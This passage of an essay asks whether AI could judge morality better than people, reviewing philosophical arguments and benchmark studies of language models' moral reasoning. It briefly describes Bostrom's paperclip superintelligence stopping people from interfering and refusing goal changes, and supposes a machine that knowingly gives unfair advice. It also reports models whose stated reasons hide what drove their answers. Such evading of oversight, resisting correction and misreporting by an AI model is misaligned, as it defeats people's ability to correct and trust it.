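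Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), made a more careful claim about a *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To the extent that ethics is a "cognitive pursuit", he argued, a superintelligence could do it better than people. He meant that if moral questions have correct answers, and reasoning and evidence can reach them, then a much better reasoner would reach them more often. He suggested that people who were unsure how to evaluate some outcome could ask the machine to estimate how they would have evaluated it after thinking for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. (Yudkowsky's proposal a year later applied much the same idea to the whole of humanity.)

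Bostrom also warned that artificial minds might easily avoid some human errors and yet make others "that not even the most hapless human would make". Delphi made such an error when it approved of genocide that made everybody happy. So a machine could have all four faults to a lesser degree than the head teacher and still make worse moral judgments.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, drops Bostrom's condition and says that a superintelligence would surpass people in three moral capacities:

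- In moral reasoning, the wording of a question sways people. A machine could use data on such biases to correct its own judgements, and could simulate the outcomes of every option.
- In carrying out moral intentions, people give in to temptation. A machine could derive all its decisions from a single set of moral goals, so that nothing else could override them.
- In moral reflection, people often can't tell what shaped their judgements, and they resist changing them. A machine could record every step of its reasoning and search the record for inconsistencies.

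Lu adds that such a machine might discover moral concepts nobody has thought of, or work out an ethics that takes proper account of what other species experience.

Part of this is true by definition. Lu defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of mental tasks, and counts moral reasoning among them, so the open question is whether anyone could build one. Some of the details are also doubtful. No machine could simulate every option in a problem with hundreds of interacting choices, for reasons of computational complexity. And correcting a bias takes more than data about it. Suppose people approve of a plan when told that it will save 200 of 600 patients, but reject the same plan when told that 400 will die. A machine can give both descriptions the same verdict, but the data don't determine which verdict is right.

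In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) avoid some of these difficulties by proposing an advisor that would work from the user's own principles and values instead of a single standard for everybody. Like Firth's observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. A head teacher who believes in second chances and one who puts victims first might get different advice about the boy. The advisor would tell both about the bullying and remind them of any warning they had given another pupil.

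Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would enhance people's moral autonomy and help them reach reflective equilibrium, including a wide version in which they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a recent attempt to build such an advisor from several language models. The proposal doesn't depend on settling which moral theory is true, so it can't guarantee that the advice will be right, only that people will act more faithfully on values they already have.

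### Can reason choose goals?

David Hume would have objected to the idea that better reasoning leads to better values. He argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason discovers facts and finds ways to get what we want, but can't tell us what to want. It isn't contrary to reason, he wrote, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he is right, *instrumental rationality*, which is skill at choosing means to given ends, is compatible with any ends. Kant and Constant may then have disagreed about lying to a murderer because they cared about different things, without either of them making a mistake in reasoning.

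The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Stuart Armstrong, who defends it, asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand people perfectly and use that understanding to stop them from interfering while it turned the Earth into paperclip factories.

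Becoming more intelligent might not improve the paperclip machine's goal either. If it considered rewriting itself to care about people, it would judge this change, like every other, by the number of paperclips that would result, and so it would refuse. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning would keep a friendly machine friendly, which is why he considers the choice of its first goals so important. He notes that the reasoning need not apply to people, because we have many competing desires and often no identifiable top goal. That may be one reason why thinking sometimes changes what people care about.

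Kantians reply that reason alone can rule out some goals. On their view, the machine acts on a principle that it could not will everyone to act on, so it reasons badly even if it makes paperclips efficiently. But the machine could reject the premises of such arguments, as a sceptic could reject Gewirth's. It could regard its own freedom as useful and people as obstacles without having any opinion about what anyone ought to do.

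Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, reply instead that goals can be irrational, as well as the means of reaching them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about what the agony will be like, and he plans efficiently. Yet most people would say he has gone wrong, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. If that is a failure of reason, the fault is in his goals.

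A follower of Hume can answer that we call this man irrational only because his preference is so unlike ours. That seems hard to believe when the preference is about agony. But even if Parfit is right, it doesn't follow that every intelligent machine would notice what is wrong with being indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, or would care if it did.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

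Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal. *Motivational internalists* say this is impossible, because a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. *Externalists* say it is possible, and that most people are motivated by their moral judgements only because they also happen to care about doing right.

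Even if the realists and the internalists are both right, a sufficiently intelligent machine could still turn people into paperclips. It would discover that doing so is wrong, and this judgement would give it some motivation to stop. But internalism, as Lu defines it, guarantees only a minimal motivation, which the machine's desire for paperclips could easily outweigh. An internalist could also say that a completely unmoved machine hasn't made a moral judgement, and has only worked out what someone who cared about morality would judge. In that case internalism determines what we should call the machine's conclusions, but doesn't make the machine any safer.

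For someone who just wants good judgements, it may not matter whether the machine cares, since it could give correct answers without caring. But it has to want to answer truthfully. If it has other goals, it may know that expelling the boy is unfair and still tell the head teacher to do it. Wanting to answer truthfully might not require feelings. Lu points out that people can intend to keep a promise out of duty even when they have little desire to, and suggests that a machine could commit itself to a moral course of action without desires in the human sense.

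Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, investigated whether people distinguish intelligence from good motives. They ran nine studies with about 3,900 people in total, nearly all of them British. In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after a scientific breakthrough. The researchers told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants rated the agent's moral competence (such as how well it understood moral norms) and moral motivation (such as how much it cared about avoiding harm) before and after the change.

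On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both agents. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.8 for OmegaAI. People also trusted OmegaAI more after the breakthrough, but their trust in Tom did not rise. In a final study, other participants said directly that becoming more intelligent would make an agent more motivated to act morally. They expected it to make the agent more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

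Myers and Everett call this inference a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They accept that today's more capable AI systems tend to agree more with people's moral judgements, but attribute this largely to training that developers add for that purpose. If so, people who trust a system because it is intelligent are relying on training that its developers could stop adding.

The participants may have been more reasonable than this suggests. An agent with very low intelligence may not understand harm or fairness well enough to care much about either, and gaining some understanding would at least make concern possible. It would be more telling if people expected an AI that already understood these things to become kinder as it became more intelligent. Two of the pilot studies started with an AI comparable to current models, and people rated it as more moral after an increase in intelligence. But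 participants in these studies rated morality in general, so they may have been thinking mainly of competence. None of the nine studies tested a machine, so they can't show whether the public is right.

### Consistent and wrong

Even a machine that aims to do right may start from mistaken moral beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery when his conscience troubles him. He has grown up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is therefore theft. He has no argument against this, so he sets out to report Jim. But when two men hunting for runaway slaves ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them, so he lies, and afterwards he thinks he has been weak.

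The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this story in 1974 to show that sympathy can be right when a person's principles are wrong. The story is also a problem for premise 3. Huck would have been more consistent if he had acted on his principles, but he would have sent Jim back to slavery. Lu lists weakness of will among the human failings that a superintelligence would not have, yet weakness of will saved Jim. A machine that derived every decision from Huck's principles would have handed him over. Lu acknowledges that a machine trying to apply objective moral facts might, in a similar way, rigidly impose harmful policies if its list of those facts was mistaken.

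Defenders of the argument for machines can reply that Huck was both ignorant and inconsistent. He knew very little about what slavery was like for Jim. An ideal observer would know, and could imagine it vividly. A good reasoner would also notice that Huck's beliefs conflict. He thinks of Jim both as a friend who deserves his loyalty and as property, and it is hard to make sense of owning a friend.

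This is a good reason to expect more knowledge and better reasoning to improve most people's judgements, since their beliefs are a mixture of true and false. But the conflict doesn't determine which belief to give up. Huck could have become consistent by deciding that Jim wasn't a friend. He would then have resembled the slaveholder in reflective equilibrium, whose mistaken beliefs all fitted together.

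An advisor that starts with its user's values could also make her more consistent in acting on mistaken ones. Suppose the head teacher sincerely believes that children from poor families need harsher punishment. An advisor that made her more consistent could lead her to expel children she would otherwise have let off out of pity. One that helped her towards wide reflective equilibrium would also show her arguments against her belief, which might persuade her. If they didn't, the advisor would have to either help her act on that belief or stop deferring to her values.

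Calling the machine's starting points facts or attitudes doesn't remove the difficulty. Lu reports an argument by Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank that an AI built to detect moral facts could misclassify a human bias as one, while an AI built to reflect human attitudes could preserve the same bias. Either AI might apply the bias more reliably than any person would.

### Judging without feeling

Huck's sympathy also suggests that a moral judge may need feelings. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss what people use in moral decisions besides reasoning, including emotions, empathy, an understanding of other people's minds, having a body, and living among others. The head teacher might see from the boy's face that he is frightened rather than defiant, and so think to ask what happened before the fight. Discussions of human ethics usually take such abilities for granted,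 but Wallach notes that robots won't have them unless somebody builds them in. It is an open question whether engineers can build versions that work as the human ones do. Wallach thinks it dangerous for robots to pretend to empathise with people when they can't feel what those people feel.

Some of the best-known evidence about feeling comes from people with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area at the front of the brain important for social emotions. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared six such patients with 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. They gave everyone 50 short scenarios and asked whether they would take the action proposed in each. Some scenarios had nothing to do with morality, some involved wrongdoing at a distance, and the rest involved harming somebody directly.

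The six patients answered most scenarios much as everyone else did. They rejected obviously terrible acts, such as abandoning your baby because you don't want to look after it. But they were significantly more likely to say they would do something directly harmful and upsetting to save more people, such as smothering their crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing everyone hiding with them.

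*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that other researchers have found the same tendency in people with frontotemporal dementia and some other kinds of frontal damage, so the evidence isn't limited to six people. Patients with ventromedial damage also sweat less than other people when they consider these dilemmas, which suggests that the thought of doing the harm upsets them less.

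Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and imagining scenes, seems to have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. Across the two groups of patients, then, stronger emotion accompanied less approval of such sacrifices.

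These results don't show which verdicts are right. Utilitarians think you should smother the baby if that is the only way to save everyone else, so they would say that the first group of patients got the answer right because emotion didn't get in the way. They say they reach such conclusions by examining their gut reactions critically, not through coldness. There is some support for this. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* explains that people with more working memory are more likely to give the utilitarian answer, and that doing another mental task at the same time slows that answer down. But that paper and *Cold or calculating?* also link utilitarian answers to weaker concern or weaker aversion to harming. Two people could therefore give the same answer, one because she has thought harder and the other because she minds the harm less.

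Another finding gives a better reason to think the patients with ventromedial damage judge badly. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect what the agent intended. Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee, and it turns out to be sugar. Nearly everybody, utilitarians included, would say she acted very badly. Someone who sees little wrong with this because nobody got hurt has missed something important.

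So in people, damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion can make some moral judgements worse and change others in ways that philosophers dispute, while leaving many as they were. A machine without emotions wouldn't necessarily judge like these patients, whose brains developed to work with a part they have now lost. Someone who loses their sense of smell may fail to notice a gas leak, but a gas detector can detect one without smelling anything. A machine might likewise take account of a stranger's fear or a poisoner's intentions without feeling anything about them. Yu and colleagues found that language models distinguish care from fairness internally and that these distinctions affect what they write, which makes this a little more plausible.

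A substitute for emotion would have to respond to the right things, though, and some of what Firth's observer knows may be impossible to learn without feeling. She can imagine what expulsion would be like for the boy. If nobody can fully know what humiliation is like without having felt it, a machine without feelings will always lack some of the relevant knowledge. It might make up for much of this by learning from what people have said about their humiliations, just as someone who has never lost a parent can learn from those who have.

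### Advice from a machine that has no life

Sparrow thinks that this kind of second-hand learning isn't enough, because a moral adviser must have lived a life of their own. His argument, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, begins with a man called Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack, a philosopher, always argued for the greatest good of the greatest number but often put his own family first, and he left no instructions. Adam loves him and can't decide what to do, so he installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would recommend. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps well.

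Sparrow expects most readers to see Adam's behaviour as a caricature of moral thinking. They wouldn't think this of Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or of Charles, who takes an engineer's advice about a noisy car. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they acted sensibly. If Adam comes to believe that the app was wrong about his father, he will feel remorse for what he did, and knowing that he took the best advice available won't comfort him.

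Sparrow concludes that a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. Adam has to make his decision himself, whereas anybody could do Brian's calculation for him. Adam can still decide wrongly, since otherwise he would have nothing to agonise over. Sparrow also concludes that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or body to show whether it means what it says. So Sparrow thinks a machine can't be wise, or even foolish, and can advise Adam only in the way that a book can.

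But Adam would also have been at fault if he had asked a wise uncle and obeyed him without another thought. The case shows that he shouldn't hand over the decision, but the app's verdict may still have been better than the one he would have reached alone. A better app might have made him think, by asking whether his father would have wanted Adam to follow his theory or the way he actually lived. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial advisors should inspire people to act morally instead of telling them what to do, partly because people who only follow instructions may lose the skill of judging for themselves.

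The claim about authority holds for only some advice. People who read Frederick Douglass on slavery in the 1840s had good reason to give his words special weight, because he had been a slave. But they could also follow an argument against slavery in an unsigned pamphlet, and its soundness didn't depend on who wrote it. Sparrow accepts that theoretical advice can come from anyone, though he thinks it often fails to move people. That limits how well a machine could persuade Adam, but it doesn't show that the machine would be wrong about what he should do.

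Gaita also thinks that being sentimental or shallow is itself a way of being wrong about a moral question, which counts against premise 1. In the argument for machines, moral faults matter only as causes of wrong answers, just as tiredness can make someone get a sum wrong but doesn't matter if she gets it right. If Adam keeps his father alive only because he dreads organising a funeral, he may choose the right option without understanding what is at stake. A machine could give the correct verdict in every such case and understand what is at stake no better than he does.

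If Gaita is right, a machine would have to see why Zack's life matters, as well as reach correct verdicts, to be a good moral reasoner. Sparrow doubts that anything incapable of remorse could see this. But such a machine might still improve people's decisions. Sparrow himself accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. A program that told the head teacher about the bullying before she expelled the boy would have helped her to treat him fairly, even if the program couldn't feel remorse.

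## How machines have done in tests of moral reasoning

People can test how well a machine handles moral questions even if they don't know whether it could understand why a life matters. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test that doesn't require people to agree on a moral theory first. They adapted Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the *moral Turing test*, the judge asks only about morality. The machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing.

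A machine that passed a moral Turing test would be able to talk about morality as people do, mistakes included. In *A moral Turing test*, a more recent study, 153 people read answers to moral scenarios from 30 other people and two versions of GPT-3.5, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. The models showed a well-known human tendency to approve more readily of sacrificing someone when the harm is impersonal, such as pulling a lever rather than pushing a man off a bridge. Copying this tendency would help a machine pass even if the tendency is a mistake.

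A machine that was noticeably fairer or more consistent than people might fail, because the judges could pick it out. Allen and colleagues therefore described a comparative version, in which judges see what a person and a machine did or said, without being told which is which, and choose the less moral one. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the person, so it can't fail by being better. But the judges apply their own moral standards, so this version can't detect a mistake that they share with the machine.

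### Advice that people prefer

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried both versions of the test on GPT-4 in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They put the same ethical questions to undergraduates and GPT-4, then showed the written answers to a representative sample of 299 US adults. Before learning that a computer was involved, the adults rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. When then asked which answers came from a computer, they guessed right more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were good enough to make people suspect a computer.

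Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT models with ordinary Americans and a professional ethicist in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In their first study, 501 Americans rated GPT-3.5's explanations of moral judgements above those of a representative sample of other Americans. In the second, 900 Americans read advice on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to the *New York Times*. Some of the advice came from GPT-4o and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper's ethics column. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

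Both studies measured how good the advice seemed. When people rated GPT-4o's advice as more "correct" than Appiah's, they were giving their own opinion, and nobody had an independent way to check it. Having many raters doesn't help much, because most of them probably like clear, polite, well-organised prose, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. A model trained to write answers that people prefer may also avoid giving good advice that is unwelcome. The two studies do establish that ordinary readers can't assume bad moral advice from a machine will sound bad.

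### Marking the reasoning

A better test would examine the reasoning itself, as *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. In others, an AI has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something that would badly damage an answer.

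For the meal, a philosopher might give +3 for recognising the friend's effort, +2 for weighing honesty against kindness, and −2 for suggesting an elaborate lie. An answer that recognised the effort, didn't weigh honesty against kindness and suggested no lie would satisfy criteria worth 5 of the 7 points, or 71%. Such a scheme doesn't have to favour one verdict, because answers in favour of eating the meal and of owning up can both mention everything that matters. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good answers in favour of opposite conclusions for 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored about the same.

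The researchers then marked the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. These were three sizes of GPT-5, three of Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, two Qwen3 models, and two openly released gpt-oss models from OpenAI. On average, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what matters and 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Models that did well on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge did no better here than models that did badly.

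This last result seems to count against Bostrom's claim that a much better reasoner would reach correct moral answers more often. But the scores partly reflect how much of the reasoning the researchers could see. For models that companies keep closed, they usually saw only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied just 27% of the criteria about logical weighing, the lowest score. When other researchers later used the same philosophers' criteria to mark its answers rather than its reasoning, it came first out of 13 models. Length also matters, because a model that writes more has more chances to satisfy a criterion. In several families of models, the smallest scored highest, and Chiu and colleagues suspect this is because it spelled out more of its steps.

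It is also hard to say whether a score of 50% or 70% is bad. The experts' own good answers, each about 500 words long, averaged 0.53 for one set and 0.55 for the other. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is no better than most of the models. The scoring formula as printed seems to run from −1 to 1, in which case 0.53 would mean satisfying about 77% of the criteria by weight. Either way, philosophers who were trying to reason well left out a good deal of what other philosophers had listed, so a model that scores 70% may not be reasoning much worse than they do.

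### Letting the models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the models' low marks come largely from the way the test works. The philosophers had to list everything that mattered in a dilemma, while the models had to write a single answer, and a good answer doesn't mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. For 100 of the dilemmas, each model wrote its own marking criteria, and another model checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared among them. The table compares the results with the scores of the models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas:

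| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria (%) | Score of its ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four are small models, with between 3 and 8 billion adjustable numbers. Zhu and Lazar reasonably conclude that even small models can identify most of what matters in these dilemmas. But the table also suggests that the new task, writing criteria, can't distinguish a good moral reasoner from a poor one. Llama 3.1 8B did better at it than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fewer than 8 points separate the best model from the worst. Scores for the models' ordinary answers are much further apart. All three large models scored above 68, and no small model scored above 59.

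One explanation is that a list is easier to write than an argument. A model can list honesty, kindness and the friend's feelings without deciding which matters most. The measure also counts only how many of the philosophers' points a list covers, so adding items never lowers a model's score. A vague criterion such as "considers everyone affected" might match several specific ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria shows knowledge, and that organising it into a sound answer is a different ability.

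Across 11 models and another 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. However, about four-fifths of the difference comes from criteria about practical wisdom, framing and admitting uncertainty. These include, for example, whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion or suggests steps that someone could take. Such qualities would improve an answer to almost any question, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of them may not count as moral considerations at all. The models and philosophers were about equal on consequences and on the obligations that come with particular roles.

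Last, they argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. For instance, a criterion might require a solution to be both suitable and humane when mentioning one point would be enough. The philosophers were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, and GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

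Some of the original criteria were probably too fussy. But making criteria easier to meet raises scores however well the models reason, and the new criteria separate the models even less than the old ones did. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, now scores 89.0, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.9. With nearly every model scoring about 89%, the test can show that none of them is hopeless but not which ones are good.

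Both teams used the same language model, gpt-oss-120b, to decide whether an answer met a criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared it with human experts on 100 dilemmas, and it scored 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement, which is respectable but leaves room for many errors. Huang and colleagues also used it in their study of models that switch between ethical theories as they reason. It rated most of these switches as lacking an explicit justification, whereas human annotators accepted 94% of a small sample as logical. The annotators may have been answering a slightly different question, but a gap this large is a reason to be careful with any result that depends on a language model's rating of a moral argument.

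### Smells, labels and the word "no"

High marks for moral reasoning would mean little if irrelevant changes to a question could alter a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices can depend on whether the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that the way researchers presented the options distorted earlier findings about the models' moral views, so those findings don't hold.

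In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and compared their responses with those of a representative sample of 285 people in the US. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, an *omission bias* that people showed to a lesser degree.

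Favouring inaction isn't obviously a mistake, since many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. But a second study, with 490 people, found a bias that no moral theory could justify. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so its recommendation could depend on how the researchers phrased the question. Suppose a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's error, and the model answers no. If she had asked whether she should keep quiet about it, the model might also have answered no, which would be the opposite advice. People didn't have this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

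Irrelevant feelings can also affect moral choices. In experiments, pleasant smells such as cinnamon rolls have made people more helpful, and the noise of a lawnmower has made them less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. They inserted a short, unrelated passage before each moral question. The passage might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the question might be whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages generally made the models less likely to choose the option that follows common moral rules, and more likely to condemn other people's behaviour.

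The largest effect Shaw and colleagues report is an average drop of more than 30% in how likely one model, Llama 3.2 3B, was to choose the right option in easy cases like the hit-and-run. Every kind of passage made this model choose worse, even the neutral ones, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral passages was only a little over 10% for the most affected model. So most of the drop seems to come from the extra text itself, not its emotional tone. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of cases.

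Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and an example from Qwen3 4B suggests why it persisted. Given an inserted passage about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, the model wrote that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence their decision. It was predicting what someone would do after an unpleasant experience rather than judging what they should do.

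Shaw and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether models are more easily distracted than people are. Of these faults, the tendency to say "no" is the clearest case of machines doing worse than people. Most models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Noticing what matters

Nearly all these tests give the model a short description of a moral problem in which almost every detail is relevant. A head teacher deciding what to do about a fight between two boys has to find the relevant details herself. A note saying that one boy had been bullying the other might be in a file full of grades, absences and dental appointments.

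Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. In their first experiment, they gave 12 cases from earlier research to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each case, the models had to list what mattered, say how much and why, reach a verdict, and identify any further information that would help. Twenty-two people did the same, and the researchers picked the best human response to each case. Another 590 people, none of them philosophers, then compared pairs of responses.

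No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the task's five parts, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its advantage was largest in identifying what mattered, but even there the results imply that readers would prefer GPT-4o's response to the human one only about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant facts. Some of the difference may come from the models' training data, which could have included the published cases but not the new ones. If so, the first experiment overstated the models' ability.

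This result doesn't contradict Zhu and Lazar's (Seth Lazar worked on both studies). A model can know a great deal about what tends to matter morally and still miss it in a particular situation, just as a driver can know every rule of the road and fail to see a cyclist. Zhu and Lazar say their conclusion applies only to structured dilemmas, and that a model might do well on those but fail where it has to discern for itself what matters. A Kantian program would need to be able to discern this before it could state a maxim.

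### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

A model that gives good reasons for a good verdict may have reached the verdict in some other way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found models doing this on other kinds of question. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning, often left out what had determined their answers.

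Kasat and colleagues looked for the same thing in ethics, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through obeying society's rules at stage 4, to acting on universal principles at stage 6. The researchers gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models: four versions of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 8B. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Language models then assigned each of more than 600 responses to a stage.

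About 86% of the responses were at stage 5 or 6, which only about 20% of people reach. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without developing the reasoning that such talk normally expresses, but they say they haven't proved this hypothesis.

The high scores themselves are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a machine that learns from books doesn't have to pass through the lower stages first, as a person growing up may have to. Kasat and colleagues also find it suspicious that each model's responses to all six dilemmas were at nearly the same stage, as if it had ignored the details of each one. But responses can appeal to the same kind of principle and still deal with the details of different cases, just as a committed Kantian might always reason at stage 6 but answer each dilemma differently.

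The models' reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from a high stage for choices that the researchers placed at a lower one. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons, not decisions. Heinz might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone's property deserves respect, so his refusal doesn't belong to any one stage. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasons came first, since a model could pick an option and then find a reason that fits it, as people often do.

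A more direct test is to remove a reason and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model's answer is that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife will die without it. A researcher could change the case so that she will recover without the drug. If the model's answer is still that he should steal it, and it can't produce another reason, then the first reason probably didn't affect the verdict.

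### What to test instead of verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. The survey found no studies that investigated whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all used tidy cases, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

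They think it is usually a mistake to mark verdicts against a correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. Pooling people's verdicts to create a correct answer doesn't help, for the reasons that List and Pettit's theorem illustrates. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, in the sense in which we expect other people to be reasonable:

- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
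- It can justify them with adequate reasons, and those are its real reasons.
- It treats morally similar cases alike.
- When it makes mistakes, they are ones that a reasonable person might make.

Snoswell and colleagues also want to know whether users can steer a model towards their own values without pushing it outside the acceptable range. They want researchers to give models the raw records of what an AI agent saw and did, without indicating that a moral problem is coming, and see whether the models notice it.

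Most of this would be a clear improvement. An advisor that asked what had happened before the fight would be more useful to the head teacher than one that matched a panel's verdicts on fights in general. The acceptable range is the weak point, because somebody has to set its limits, and in 1800 nearly everyone would have put votes for women outside them.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues similarly distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports their concern about a *facsimile problem*, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas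 and colleagues also emphasise that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, and that a model has to handle non-moral and irrelevant ones too.

One way to test whether a model is only imitating moral reasoning is to take a famous case and remove what makes it a moral problem. For example, a runaway trolley could be heading for five crash-test dummies, with a person on the other track. A model that recommends diverting the trolley is responding to the familiar wording, since the diversion would kill a person to save dummies. Researchers would need less obvious cases than this to catch more than the crudest imitation. They would also need to keep writing new ones, because published cases end up in the next model's training text.

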